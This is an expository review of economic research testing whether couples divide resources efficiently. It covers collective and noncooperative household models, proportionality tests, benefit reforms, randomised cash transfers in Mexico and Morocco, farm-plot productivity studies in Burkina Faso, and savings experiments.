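Naidoo (2014), in *The Power of Tests for Pareto Efficiency Within the Family*, lists 20 studies of how families divide resources. Thirteen support efficiency and five reject it in some form, but two of those five concern farmland and the other three risk and borrowing. Surveys of what households buy have nearly always supported efficiency. Naidoo argues that most of them would have supported it even if the couples had been inefficient.

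He compares efficient couples with noncooperative ones, in which each partner controls their own money. Both can satisfy proportionality, because in both every distribution factor affects spending through a single number. That number is the Pareto weight in the efficient couple and A's share of the money in the noncooperative one.

One of Naidoo's examples, given here with a household income of £100 and heating as the shared good, shows how completely the two can coincide.

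| Income | Heating | A's own spending | B's own spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has £80, B has £20 | £56 | £24 | £20 |
| A has £70, B has £30 | £49 | £21 | £30 |

These purchases could come from a noncooperative couple in which, living alone, A would spend 70 per cent of any income on heating and B would spend 40 per cent. B also wants a warm house, but A already spends so much on heating that B does best to pay nothing, so A pays for all of it. On the first row's figures, A would give up to £1 of personal spending for another £1 of heating, and B would give up to about 24p. Both would therefore be better off if A paid 85p and B paid 15p for that extra heating. Their spending is inefficient because they don't do this.

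The same purchases could also come from an efficient couple in which B has no interest in heating and A's Pareto weight equals A's share of the income. The couple wastes nothing, because B would not pay anything for a warmer house. The purchases are the same at every split of income in the table. As Naidoo points out, someone who sees only the totals can't tell whether B is taking advantage of A or doesn't care about the shared good.

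Naidoo proves that the example generalizes. If a pattern of purchases satisfies proportionality and spending on each good changes linearly with income and the distribution factors, then near any given point, some efficient couple and some noncooperative couple would both produce that pattern. So when prices don't vary, no test of household totals can pass all efficient couples and reject all inefficient ones.

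Even the wasteful couple in the example has no single ranking, since its purchases change when income moves from A to B. A survey in which couples fail income pooling and satisfy proportionality shows that they do not act on a single ranking, but it does not show that they avoid waste together.

Chiappori and Naidoo later found that the two kinds of couple overlap less than this suggests. An efficient couple could produce any noncooperative pattern of purchases, at least near a given point, but most efficient patterns fit no noncooperative couple. Suppose A pays for the heating and the children's school trips, and B pays for the car. If the couple don't cooperate, A's money can be inferred from the heating bill. If two such households have the same tastes and the same heating bill but different total incomes, the extra income in the richer one must belong to B. Both households should therefore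 spend the same amount on school trips, and on anything that only A consumes, such as A's tobacco. Two efficient households with the same heating bill would do this only by coincidence.

An economist who finds that couples satisfy proportionality but break this further pattern can therefore reject the noncooperative model and keep the collective one. If couples satisfy both, Chiappori and Naidoo would favour the noncooperative model, provided the test was strong enough to detect a violation. The economist has to know that the household shares at least one of the goods. The conditions on private goods also rule nothing out when spending rises linearly with income, the case Naidoo used for his proof. Chiappori and Naidoo work out the test for a standard demand formula but don't apply it to a survey.

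Price data can also distinguish the models, since a noncooperative couple generally departs from symmetry by more than the collective model allows. The Canadian result, which uses prices, is therefore stronger evidence for efficiency than the French one. But Naidoo notes an exception that Lechene and Preston proved in *Noncooperative Household Demand* (2011). A noncooperative couple passes the collective price test if the amount of the shared good has no effect on how each partner divides their personal spending among goods. For example, the test may detect the inefficiency if a warmer house leads people to buy fewer jumpers and more books, but it won't if the mix stays the same.

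Purchases can also be inconsistent with efficiency. Chiappori and Naidoo cite a 2011 study by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, which gives an example of prices and purchases that fit a noncooperative couple but no efficient one. When a couple's purchases pass an efficiency test on price data, what that result rules out therefore depends on how prices moved and on what the couple shares.

### Burkina Faso and the all-or-nothing test

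Dauphin and colleagues raise a different objection to the usual proportionality test. They argue that economists have applied it to goods for which it has no meaning, and so have passed households that should have failed.

In the collective model, an efficient couple has a single Pareto weight, which represents the balance of power between them. Distribution factors affect spending only by changing this weight, so spending on each good should respond to all of them or to none. A couple whose food budget responds only to the husband's assets, and whose school spending responds only to the wife's, is not efficient in the model's sense. The standard test compares the ratio of two factors' effects across all goods. When one or both effects are close to zero, the ratio is so imprecise that almost any value is compatible with the data.

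They applied both tests to data from a survey that Dauphin carried out in early 1999 in Passoré, a poor farming province of Burkina Faso. The sample included 392 households with one wife and 117 with two. Interviewers asked how much each spouse spent on clothing and hairdressing for themselves, for each other and for their children, so the data show who received these goods.

The two distribution factors were the wife's share of household income and the length of the marriage. In this region a husband may save for years to afford the marriage payment for a second wife, so his threat to take one becomes more believable with time, and the first wife's position weakens.

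Households with one wife spent less on the husband's clothing and hairdressing, and more on the children's, when the wife had a larger share of the income. They spent more on the husband's and less on the wife's when the couple had been married longer. But spending on the children's clothing and hairdressing had no statistically significant relationship to the length of the marriage, and spending on the wife's had none to her share of income. Dauphin and colleagues conclude that these households fail the all-or-nothing test. On the same data, the households pass the standard proportionality test, with a p-value of 13.5 per cent.

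The all-or-nothing verdict is open to question, because an effect that is not statistically significant need not be zero. The estimated effect of a wife's income share on her own clothing and hairdressing is larger than its effect on the children's, but less precise. Another test in the same study does not have this weakness. It checks whether the effects of both factors on all the goods could come from a single underlying number, and rejects that with a p-value of 0.01 per cent. So the standard test did not detect a pattern in these data that one Pareto weight can't explain.

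Dauphin and colleagues report that households with two wives also fail the test of efficiency, even though a second Pareto weight lets the model fit more spending patterns. When the second wife brought in a larger share of the income, households spent more on her clothing and hairdressing and on her children's, with no detectable change for the first wife or the first wife's children.

The study also used a version of the test that treats spending on one good as a proxy for the balance of power. Bourguignon and colleagues had expected this version to be more reliable, but it works only if a distribution factor predicts spending on that good well, and neither factor did in Burkina Faso. Dauphin and colleagues suspect that other surveys have the same problem. None of the earlier studies they reviewed that used this version had reported checking for it.

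They then reread ten published or circulated studies that economists had taken as support for the collective model. Four are consistent with the all-or-nothing rule, including the French and Canadian studies. Four violate it, and the other two could not test it because no distribution factor had a significant effect. One violation comes from Bangladesh, where Quisumbing and Maluccio (2003), in *Resources at Marriage and Intrahousehold Allocation*, studied the assets that husbands and wives had when they married. Spending on food responded only to the husband's assets, and spending on children's clothing only to the husband's schooling. These households had passed the study's own proportionality test.

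Dauphin and colleagues call this exercise informal, because they had only the published estimates and could not test all the effects jointly. It also relies on the same inference from "not significant" to "no effect". Even so, it shows that some of the favourable results rest on little evidence. In both the French and the Canadian studies, each distribution factor had a significant effect on only two categories of spending, so most of the seven or nine categories in the proportionality tests contributed very little.

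### How defenders of efficiency can reply

Households can fail the proportionality test without being wasteful. Chiappori and Naidoo note that the distribution factors may be invalid or the statistical model may be wrong. In the Burkina Faso study, the length of the marriage may be an invalid factor because couples who have been married longer tend to have older children, who may need more expensive clothes. The study controls for the spouses' ages and the number of children under 16, but the children's own ages could still matter. If they do, the length of the marriage affects what parents want to buy as well as who has power, and the test can't show whether households are efficient.

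If the households in Passoré really violate proportionality, they are neither efficient couples nor noncooperative couples of the kind Naidoo describes. Dauphin and colleagues therefore have evidence against the collective model but not for its main alternative.

*Decision-Making in Complex Households* (Rangel and Thomas, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion about the same country, using detailed data on farm households in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives have recognised rights over their own plots of land. Rangel and Thomas measured each person's bargaining power by the plots that person owned, which is arguably a better measure than income shares or the length of a marriage. Consumption was consistent with efficiency in households headed by a monogamous couple with no adult sons living there. The same was true of more complex households, including those with several wives, once the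 model allowed for more than two decision-makers.

This reply answers Dauphin and colleagues' objection better than it answers Naidoo's. Plot ownership affects how much money each spouse controls. If spouses kept their harvests separate and paid for different shared goods, their spending could respond to plot ownership in the same proportions as an efficient couple's would.

One way around the problem is to specify both models in full, including people's tastes, and see which fits better. Del Boca and Flinn (2012), in *Endogenous Household Interaction*, did this with 2005 American data on paid work and housework. They allowed some couples to cooperate and others not to, and estimated that more than three-quarters cooperated. This is more informative than another passed proportionality test, because the results could have favoured the noncooperative model. The estimate depends on their assumptions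 about couples' tastes and about how housework produces things both partners value.

Naidoo does not claim that families are wasteful. He grants that there are theoretical reasons to doubt that waste would last in a long partnership. But he notes that the waste in his model is relative. Each partner is still better off than they would be alone, so either may put up with some free-riding by the other rather than leave.

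He also describes data that could settle the matter. In the earlier example, the couple have £100, and A wants to put 70 per cent of any income into heating while B wants to put in 40 per cent. If they decide separately and B has all the income, B spends £40 on heating. As income moves to A, B cuts back, and heating falls to £34. It stays there while A has between about £15 and £49, because both partners are paying and each offsets the other's changes. It then rises to £70 when A has everything. If the couple are efficient, heating is lowest, at £40, when B has all the power, and rises steadily to £70 as A gains power.

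The two models therefore give different predictions for the households that spend least on shared goods. In the noncooperative model, both partners in these households have money and spend some of it on themselves, whereas in the efficient model, the partner who cares more about the shared good has no power and nothing to spend on personal goods. To use this test, an economist would need to know each partner's income, observe couples with every split of income, and identify a shared good and a personal good for each partner. Power would also have to vary over its full range, and the partners' tastes would have to meet further conditions. Naidoo notes that even this partial breakdown of who consumes what is more than most studies have used.

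## Evidence from benefit reforms and randomised payments

Couples partly choose who earns what, but not who receives a government payment when the law or a lottery decides it. When Parliament moves a benefit from fathers to mothers, the change applies to couples whether or not they love clothes. If purchases then change while total income stays the same, the couples' tastes are unlikely to explain it.

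Bourguignon and colleagues describe how doubts about earnings led economists to look for sources of power that couples don't choose. One is South Africa's state pension, which the government extended to a large black population it had previously left out. Duflo (1999) found that the effect on children's health depended heavily on whether a woman or a man received the money. Another is the generosity of benefits for single parents. Couples who stay together don't receive these benefits, but the benefits make it easier for a mother to leave. Rubalcava and Thomas (2000) found that wives worked less and husbands worked more where these benefits were more generous.

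Neither case involved random assignment. Households with a grandmother of pension age may differ from those with a grandfather in ways that affect children, and places with generous benefits may differ from places without them.

### The British reform

Britain's switch to child benefit in the late 1970s came closer to an ideal test because, in most families, it moved support for the same children from the father's pay to the mother. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) used the Family Expenditure Survey to compare families' purchases before and after the change. They found that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's. Clothing suits the test because researchers can tell roughly who will wear it from purchase records alone. Bourguignon and colleagues list the study among the rejections of income pooling.

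The benefit's name might explain part of the result, since parents may feel that money called child benefit should be spent on children, whoever receives it. *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2015) reports that Edmonds (2002) looked for such an effect in Slovenia's child benefit and found none. The name also would not explain higher spending on mothers' own clothes.

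Economists later disputed whether the reform caused the shift. Other changes over the same years could also have affected spending, such as changes in fashion, the relative price of men's and women's clothes, or the number of wives with jobs. Childless couples offer a check because they lived through the same years without receiving child benefit. *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse* found no similar shifts in their spending, which makes a general trend less likely but doesn't rule out one that affected only parents, such as more mothers going out to work.

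### Mexico's payments to mothers

In 1997 Mexico launched PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural mothers if their children attended school and the family kept up with health visits. The grant came to about a fifth of the average recipient household's income. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until late 1999.

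This lottery determined which villages got the money but not which parent received it, because the programme always paid women. Families in the chosen villages therefore became richer at the same time as mothers gained control of more of the income. To test income pooling, economists have to estimate how the extra money alone would have changed purchases and then check whether actual purchases differ from that estimate.

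Attanasio and Lechene (2013), in *Efficient responses to targeted cash transfers*, start from a puzzle about food. Poor families usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer. By May 1999, families in the PROGRESA villages were consuming about 16 per cent more than families in the waiting villages, yet food took up about 80 per cent of the budget in both. Changes within the food budget were also smaller than expected. The table shows how each food's share of food spending differed between the two groups of villages, in percentage points. The middle column gives the difference predicted from the spending patterns of families in the waiting villages, given the rise in food spending and schooling.

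| Food | Actual difference | Predicted from waiting villages | Predicted when power can matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starches | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.9 |
| Pulses | −0.8 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Fruit and vegetables | +1.0 | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| Meat, fish and dairy | +2.5 | +3.8 | +2.5 |
| Other foods | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 |

Attanasio and Lechene conclude that giving the money to women changed what families wanted to buy. The gaps between the first two columns are more than twice their standard errors for starches and for fruit and vegetables, which is respectable evidence that something besides income mattered. The close match in the last column is less impressive because the model behind it used data from the PROGRESA villages and included a separate term for living in one, so it was almost bound to be more accurate.

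PROGRESA also required mothers to attend health and nutrition classes, which could have changed the family diet without any change in power. Single mothers provide a check, because they received the same payments under the same conditions but had no husband to gain power over. Attanasio and Lechene found that the programme had no significant effect on any food's share in these households once they accounted for total food spending. But the villages had few single mothers, so the check could have missed a real effect.

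### Testing efficiency in the same villages

Economists need a second distribution factor besides the payment to check proportionality, because the test compares the two factors' effects across goods. Bobonis (2009) paired PROGRESA with rainfall and did not reject efficiency. Attanasio and Lechene object that Bobonis never justified his assumption that rain changes the balance of power between Mexican spouses, and even presented evidence against it. They also point out that his version of the test requires a continuous factor, but he used whether a family lived in a PROGRESA village, which takes only two values. Many families in his data spent nothing on some of the goods, so he had to replace the zeros with arbitrary numbers.

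Their own second factor is the relative strength of the spouses' families. They argue that a wife with several siblings nearby has more support in a dispute than one who has none. The survey covered every household in each village, and Spanish naming customs give each person a surname from each parent, so they could work out who was related to whom. They controlled for relatives who came to eat with the family, since siblings might affect the food bill by sharing meals.

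The two factors' effects are close to proportional. For a given total spent on food, living in a PROGRESA village raised the share of starches by 3.5 percentage points, and lowered the share of fruit and vegetables by 1.7 points and that of meat, fish and dairy by 1.9 points. Going from the lowest to the highest value of the family measure changed the same three shares by −1.5, +1.0 and +0.9 points. The ratios of the first set of effects to the second are about −2.3, −1.7 and −2.1, which is as close to equal as one could hope for with estimates this rough.

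The minus signs mean that the two factors push purchases in opposite directions, but they should push in the same direction if both strengthen the wife. The working paper is ambiguous about whose share the sibling measure records. Its formula gives the husband's share of the couple's siblings, in which case bargaining predicts opposite signs. But it describes an alternative measure, based on the siblings' wealth, as the wife's share, and the two measures are almost perfectly correlated, which suggests that both record the wife's share. Proportionality holds under either reading, but the claim that power explains the pattern holds only if the sibling measure is the husband's share.

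For their formal test, they used the version that gauges the balance of power by spending on one good, here meat, fish and dairy. Once they controlled for that spending, the programme's estimated effect on starches fell from 3.5 percentage points to 0.4, and no remaining effect was statistically significant, as efficiency requires.

They stress that the estimate itself shrank, so added noise doesn't fully explain the result. But the standard error also rose, from 1 point to 2.7 for starches and from 0.4 points to 6 for fruit and vegetables, so the test would have missed an effect on fruit and vegetables several times as large as the original one. The households' purchases are compatible with efficiency, but a fairly wasteful household could also have passed the test.

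### Younger and older couples

Angelucci and Garlick (2014), in *Heterogeneity and Aggregation*, tested PROGRESA households again and got a different answer. They covered 13 categories of spending, including clothing, health and school costs as well as food. Their second distribution factor was the share of women in the local population, on the theory that a wife has less power where her husband could more easily find another partner. They left out families with children about to start secondary school, because the programme directly changed those families' school costs.

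They rejected efficiency for the sample as a whole. When they split the sample by the age of the household head, at 39, they rejected it only for the younger households. (The abstract of their draft reverses this finding, but the text and the results agree.) The difference could arise because young couples have yet to learn each other's wishes, or because threats to leave are more believable early in a marriage.

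Angelucci and Garlick lean instead towards a difference between generations as the explanation. They divided the households again using an index of the age gap between the spouses, the head's education and the husband's age. They rejected efficiency among couples who were younger, better educated and closer in age, and did not reject it among the rest. The pattern held when they dropped the husband's age from the index. Since education and the age gap barely change over a marriage, time spent together can't easily explain the pattern.

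The evidence for a difference between young and old is weaker than their wording suggests. They describe the rejection for younger households as strong, but it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and not even at that level in one of their four versions of the test. The split by education and age gap gives a stronger rejection, at the 5 per cent level. They don't report a test of whether the two age groups differ from each other, and they could distinguish the groups' responses to particular factors in very few cases.

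The proportionality test may also have been easier for older households to pass, because it can detect little when bargaining power has little effect on purchases. Older households' purchases responded less to the two distribution factors, and they had fewer school-age children, so their grants were smaller.

The share of women in the population is a questionable measure of bargaining power. Households in places with more women spent less on men's clothing and tobacco, whereas we would expect them to spend more if a surplus of women weakened wives. Such places also tend to have lost men to emigration, and they are richer, either of which could affect spending for reasons unrelated to bargaining. A failed test that relies on this share might therefore show only that it is a poor measure of bargaining power.

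Even so, the comparison with Attanasio and Lechene is useful because they looked only at how families divided their food budget. A couple who eat together may spend efficiently on food but not on clothes, school costs or fuel.

### Mothers or fathers in Morocco

A trial in Morocco randomised which parent received payments as well as which districts received them. Benhassine and colleagues evaluated Tayssir, an education ministry programme for poor rural areas, from 2008 to 2010. A lottery assigned 260 school districts to the programme and 60 to a comparison group. About half of the programme districts paid mothers and half paid fathers. Within each half, some districts required regular attendance, while others presented the money as help with schooling but attached no conditions. Households received roughly $8 to $13 a month per child, and the average household's payments equalled about 5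 per cent of its spending.

The programme raised school attendance, and it made almost no difference whether fathers or mothers received the money. At the end of the second year, 74 per cent of children in the comparison group were attending school. Unconditional payments to fathers raised attendance by 7.4 percentage points. Paying mothers instead added another 0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.4, so the data are hard to reconcile with a gap of much more than 3 points in either direction. Children's results on a basic arithmetic test didn't depend on the recipient either.

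This precise result about schooling appears to match what the unitary model predicts. But the trial may not have shifted much power to mothers. Only 33 per cent of designated mothers collected the money alone, compared with 70 per cent of designated fathers. Another 14 per cent of mothers went with their husbands, and 40 per cent with someone else from the household. Men usually handle money and do the shopping in these villages, so a mother could be the official recipient and still have little control over the cash.

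School attendance is also unlikely to reveal disagreement between parents. Parents had to enrol at the school, and the programme used leaflets to urge them not to leave their child's seat empty. By the second year, parents under every version of the programme had become more confident that education pays. Money wasn't the main obstacle, since a year's payments for one child were 600 to 1,000 dirhams and primary schooling cost 180 on average. If the programme persuaded both parents that school was worthwhile, each would have sent the children regardless of which parent received the cash.

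### Why income pooling can hold without a single utility function

A unitary household spends the same whoever receives a payment, but so do several other kinds of household. In an efficient couple with different tastes, changing who receives the payment may not change either partner's bargaining power. Suppose that power depends on how well off each partner would be after a divorce, and that the mother would then keep the children and receive their benefit. Paying her instead of her husband during the marriage doesn't change what she would have if she left, so it doesn't strengthen her bargaining position. The couple would pass this test of the unitary model even though a change in divorce law might greatly change what they buy.

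Power may also shift by too little to notice. Among the Canadian couples studied by Browning and Chiappori, raising the wife's share of income by 80 percentage points moved only 1.6 per cent of the budget into women's clothing. At that rate, shifting a payment worth 5 per cent of income from the husband to the wife would move about 0.1 per cent of the budget. This calculation is crude, and Moroccan villages differ from Canada, but it suggests that a trial with small payments could easily miss a real difference in tastes.

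Researchers would also miss a large shift in power if they measured something that both partners want equally. Parents who agree about school but quarrel about tobacco will look unitary in a study of schooling. Clothing was a better choice in the British case because the partners' interests in it differ.

Couples who don't cooperate can also pass the test. Chiappori and Mazzocco explain that partners who both pay towards the same shared good can offset changes in each other's income. If a benefit moves to the mother, she may spend more on the children and the father correspondingly less, and the couple may still spend too little on them by their own standards. The father can do this only until he has nothing left to withdraw, so a small payment is more likely than a large one to produce a null result.

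A null result therefore puts a limit on how much the recipient could matter for one outcome at one size of payment. It can't establish that the household has a single ranking, and it isn't evidence of efficiency. A difference between recipients is more informative about whether the household has a single ranking, because a household with one fixed utility function would have treated the two payments alike if they differed only in who received them.

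However well the lottery worked, its results would not show whether couples are efficient, because an inefficient couple can also buy different things when the payment goes to the other partner. In Mexico the second distribution factor came from family ties or the local population, neither of which was randomised, so the tests of efficiency there depend on how well those factors measure power within the couple.

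## Evidence from farm records and experiments with couples

Farm records can be used to test whether a household is efficient without measuring each partner's power. In much of West Africa, husbands and wives in the same household farm separate plots. A bigger total harvest lets both of them have more, whatever they want and whoever has more say. An efficient household therefore uses its labour and fertiliser wherever they add most to output, and decides separately how to share the harvest.

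Suppose a husband and wife each have a millet plot of equal size and quality, and they have 100 hours of work to divide between the two plots. A plot's harvest in kilograms is ten times the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. If the couple spend 80 hours on his plot and 20 on hers, they harvest 89 and 45 kilograms, or 134 in all. If they spend 50 hours on each, they harvest 71 from each plot, or about 141 in all. She could then give him 20 kilograms, leaving her with 51 and him with 91, which is more than either had before. The uneven division of work is therefore inefficient even if both spouses are entirely selfish.

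For any one crop, an efficient household solves this problem:

maximise the sum of G(Fi, Mi, Ai) over all plots i, given the total hours available

Here Fi and Mi are the hours that women and men work on plot i, Ai is its area, and G gives the harvest. Neither the Pareto weight μ nor anyone's tastes appear. If extra work brings diminishing returns, the solution gives two similar plots the same harvest, whoever controls them. The production test checks whether real households farm this way.

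### Men's and women's plots in Burkina Faso

The best-known production test is in *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household* (Udry, 1995). It uses a survey of 150 farming households in six villages of Burkina Faso. Interviewers visited about every ten days and recorded the work, manure and harvest on each plot. The data cover 4,655 plots over three seasons, from 1981 to 1983. In more than half of the yearly household records, the head and at least one of his wives grew the same crop on different plots.

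Udry compared only plots that members of the same household had planted with the same crop in the same year, and adjusted for size, soil, slope and location. Women's plots yielded 27,700 CFA francs less per hectare than men's (about $85 at the time), which is over 30 per cent of the average yield. The gap was a third of the average yield for millet, 47 per cent for white sorghum and 26 per cent for a group of vegetable crops in which women specialised. In the raw averages, women's crops were worth more per hectare, at about 105,000 francs against 80,000 for men's. But women's plots were on average about a seventh of the size of men's, small plots yielded far more per hectare, and women grew different crops.

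These households farmed women's plots less intensively. Men and children worked far fewer hours per hectare on women's plots than on similar plots held by men, and almost all the manure went on men's land. Because each extra load of manure adds less to the harvest than the last, a household could have raised its total harvest by moving some manure from the husband's plots to the wife's.

Udry estimates that households could have produced 5.89 per cent more of the crops that both men and women grew by reallocating the labour and fertiliser they already used on those crops. The loss can be this small despite a 30 per cent yield gap because most of the labour and fertiliser missing from the wife's plot is producing crops on the husband's. In the millet example, her plot yields half as much as his, yet the couple lose only about 5 per cent of the possible harvest. *Gender Differentials in Farm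 Productivity*, a related analysis of plot data from Burkina Faso by Alderman, Hoddinott, Udry and colleagues, puts the possible gain higher, at 10 to 20 per cent.

Udry estimated that reallocating inputs among all the households in a village would have raised output by 13 per cent, more than reallocating them within each household would have. Living together therefore seems to remove much, but not all, of the waste found among neighbours.

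Even among plots controlled by men, those of the household head yielded more than those of other men, mostly his sons, by about 18 per cent of the average yield. Udry found no yield gap between men's and women's plots in the Sahelian region, the poorest of the three in the survey.

### Differences between plots that surveys miss

The production test compares plots that look alike in the records. If women's land is worse in ways the survey didn't record, an efficient household would put less work into it. Udry addresses this objection indirectly by leaving soil, slope and location out of the comparison. The gap barely changes, so on those measures women's land was about as good as men's. For poor land to explain the gap, women's plots would have to be worse only in unrecorded ways.

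Udry describes how that could happen. Wives usually get their land through marriage, and a suitor who knows his soil better than the bride's family does could offer a plot that looks better than it is.

Other explanations are easier to check. The gap persists within 100 metres of the house, which suggests that it doesn't arise because the walk makes distant plots efficient to neglect. Children worked less on women's plots than on men's, which suggests that the gap also doesn't arise because children learn to farm on their mothers' plots, a benefit the recorded harvest would leave out.

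Rangel and Thomas ran the production test on a 2014 national survey of Burkina Faso and found a similar result: plots owned by women were about 25 per cent less productive than comparable plots owned by men in the same household. They then applied the test to plots owned by the same farmer, where it should find no gap because a farmer has no obvious reason to waste effort across their own land. They compared the last plot that each of 1,481 farmers listed for the interviewer with that farmer's other plots. The last plot was 9.2 per cent less productive, a gap nearly four times its standard error. Rangel and Thomas conclude that farmers know things about their plots that surveys don't record, and that the production test counts sensible responses to this knowledge as waste.

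This shows that a failed production test doesn't prove waste, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. People may list their worst or least-used field last, so we should expect some difference, and the gap between women's and men's plots is almost three times as large. In *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice* (2024), Nikiema and Bitibale still described the roles of observed and unobserved factors as unresolved.

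Poor soil may itself be a sign of inefficiency. Rangel and Thomas cite a 2008 study of Ghana by Goldstein and Udry, which found that women were less likely than men to leave land fallow. Resting a field restores its fertility, but a farmer who rests land allotted by the village may lose the right to it, and women held more land of that kind. A household that puts little work into a wife's exhausted field may be making the best of this year's soil, but the earlier decision to keep planting it would have been wasteful. This can't explain the 2014 result, because Rangel and Thomas looked only at land that people owned, where women left their plots fallow about as often as men did.

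The gap may also depend on who lives in the household. Among couples with no other adults, Rangel and Thomas estimate it at 14 per cent, which they can't distinguish from zero. Where a couple lives with an adult son, it is between 36 and 39 per cent. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the types of household differ. Kazianga and Wahhaj (2015) reject efficient production in both nuclear and extended families, but find that yields on individual plots are close to those on jointly farmed plots only in nuclear families.

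### The same households in the market

The same households failed the production test in 2014 and passed the spending tests of Rangel and Thomas. Judging by how purchases responded to local prices, couples without an adult son at home behaved like two decision makers, while couples with an adult son at home and households where a man had several wives behaved like three.

The finding for larger households is weaker evidence of efficiency than the finding for couples, because the main analysis uses seven categories of spending, the minimum for testing a household of three. The conclusion did not change when Rangel and Thomas used eight or nine categories, which makes the test slightly better able to detect inefficiency.

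The two results don't contradict each other, although Rangel and Thomas treat them as a reason to distrust the production test. A household could spend its money efficiently and still farm wastefully, because a spending test takes the household's budget as given. The test can show that a couple divide £100 without waste, but not that they could have had £106 if they had moved some manure in the spring.

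Spending tests are also easier to pass. Agüero (2003), in *Are Intra-household Allocations Efficient?*, tested 1,224 childless couples in urban Brazil, using each partner's income from sources such as rents and pensions, and could not reject efficiency. Agüero then ran the test on simulated data and found that it often failed to detect inefficiency. Some of the disagreement between farm studies and spending studies may therefore come from the tests rather than the households.

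### Rain that favours one spouse's crops

Couples can also waste the chance to protect each other from bad luck. Suppose each spouse earns £60 in a good year and £20 in a bad one, and one has a good year whenever the other has a bad one. If they split their earnings equally, each has £40 every year instead of swinging between £60 and £20. If an extra pound matters more to each of them in a bad year, both would prefer the steady £40, so they lose by keeping their money separate.

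An efficient couple who can commit to a plan in advance would therefore not let one year's luck change how they divide their money. Duflo and Udry (2004), in *Intrahousehold Resource Allocation in Côte d'Ivoire*, tested this with rainfall. Crops need rain at different times of year, so a wet spring may help one spouse's crops more than the other's. If the couple pool their luck, rain should affect what they buy only by changing how much they can spend in total. For any good, the ratio

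(effect of the rain on spending on that good) ÷ (effect of the rain on total spending)

should be the same whichever crop the rain favours.

Duflo and Udry used a 1980s survey of just over 800 farm households, each interviewed in two consecutive years. They sorted crops into three groups: men's cash crops such as cocoa and coffee, women's crops such as plantain and vegetables, and yams. Men grow the yams too, but custom requires them to use the proceeds for the whole household. Duflo and Udry predicted each household's income from each group from rainfall alone, then compared how its purchases changed. The table shows the approximate percentage change in spending when the predicted income from each group rises by 10 per cent. The figures come from the estimates in Duflo's 2008 lecture notes, *Testing Household Models*.

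| Spending on | Men's cash crops | Yams | Women's crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +1.3 | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| Alcohol and tobacco | +8.7 | −4.7 | +15.4 |
| Jewellery and other prestige goods | +6.8 | −2.7 | +9.9 |
| Education | −1.0 | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Food from the market | −0.3 | +0.9 | +4.1 |

If the couples pooled their risks, every row would be a multiple of the first. Duflo and Udry reject this for alcohol and tobacco, prestige goods, and purchased food. They fail to reject it for total food, including what the family grows, and narrowly fail to reject it for education.

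Women spent their extra money on more food, but also on alcohol, tobacco and jewellery, which doesn't fit the simple view that mothers spend on the family and fathers on themselves. The earner's sex also can't explain why cocoa and yam income are spent differently. Good years for either crop raise men's income, but spending on tobacco and jewellery rises after a good cocoa year and, if anything, falls after a good yam year. If extra income mattered only by giving the earner more power, we would expect the two crops to have similar effects.

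The main risk in this design is that rain might affect purchases in some other way. A good yam harvest could make yams cheap locally, for example, or a season of heavy work could make people hungrier. Duflo and Udry found that rain had almost no effect on the local price of most goods once they accounted for regional changes. They also found that the rain that favoured different crops changed household labour, hired labour and family size no more than its effect on total spending would predict. These checks make the alternatives less likely, although the survey didn't record labour for each crop separately.

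This failure is in one respect less damaging than wasted manure, because a couple whose balance of power shifts with every harvest may still waste nothing within any one year. But they lose the protection that a steady arrangement would have given them both, and Duflo and Udry don't estimate how much that protection would have been worth.

Josephson (2022), in *Intra-Household Management of Resources*, applied a similar test to 850 households in Malawi that sold crops and took part in surveys in both 2010 and 2013. The surveys recorded who managed the money from each crop, so Josephson could separate income managed by men, by women and by two people together. Keeping joint income separate matters because classing it by its main manager more than triples the income attributed to men. Josephson rejected pooling for nine of ten kinds of spending, including schooling, health care and clothing.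 The exception was food, the largest item in most budgets.

The Malawian test is weaker than the Ivorian one because its main measure is total rainfall over the season, and more rain raised all three kinds of income. Duflo and Udry could better separate one spouse's luck from the other's because they could compare rain in different seasons, which helped some crops and not others. But Josephson's result for food matches theirs, and it held both in communities that trace descent through mothers and in those that don't.

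An experiment can vary income with random payments instead of relying on rainfall. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe one in which members of a household received temporary windfalls at random, and researchers recorded each person's income and consumption every week. The windfalls were public knowledge, so nobody could hide them, and they were temporary, so they shouldn't have changed anyone's long-run power. Even so, the recipients spent and saved them privately.

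### Hidden money and separate savings

Partners may share less when they can conceal what they have. Ashraf (2009), in *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making*, tested this with married people in the Philippines by varying what their spouses knew about a financial choice. When the choice was private, men put the money into their own accounts. When their wives could see it, men committed the money to spending that benefited themselves. When men had to discuss the choice with their wives first, they put the money into their wives' accounts.

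The effect depended more on who controlled the household's savings than on the person's sex. Men whose wives controlled the savings reacted more strongly, and so did women whose husbands controlled them. We would expect this if people were trying to keep money from a spouse who would otherwise decide how to use it.

The experiment shows that information changes what couples do, but it does not show how much they waste. Moving money from one spouse's account to the other's may only change who benefits. Waste arises if someone accepts a worse use of the money to keep control of it, as the men who tied up money in purchases while their wives watched may have done. If such a man and his wife would both have preferred to save the cash, the purchase left them both worse off.

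Schaner (2015), in *Do Opposites Detract*, found a case in which couples gave up interest on their savings. Schaner offered married couples in rural Kenya joint and individual bank accounts, set the interest rates at random and measured how patient each spouse was about money. If the joint account pays 10 per cent a year and the wife's own account pays 4 per cent, each 1,000 shillings she keeps in her own account costs the couple 60 shillings a year. A couple who wanted only the largest total would move the money to the joint account.

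Couples with similar patience made less use of costly individual accounts and responded strongly to differences in interest rates. Couples with different levels of patience did not, and they gave up significantly more interest. Schaner's earlier paper, *Intrahousehold Preference Heterogeneity, Commitment, and Strategic Savings*, gives a theory of why. A patient wife may expect her husband to spend their joint savings too soon. If he can't bind himself to wait, she may do better to put money where he can't reach it, even at a lower interest rate, because this gives her control over when they spend it.

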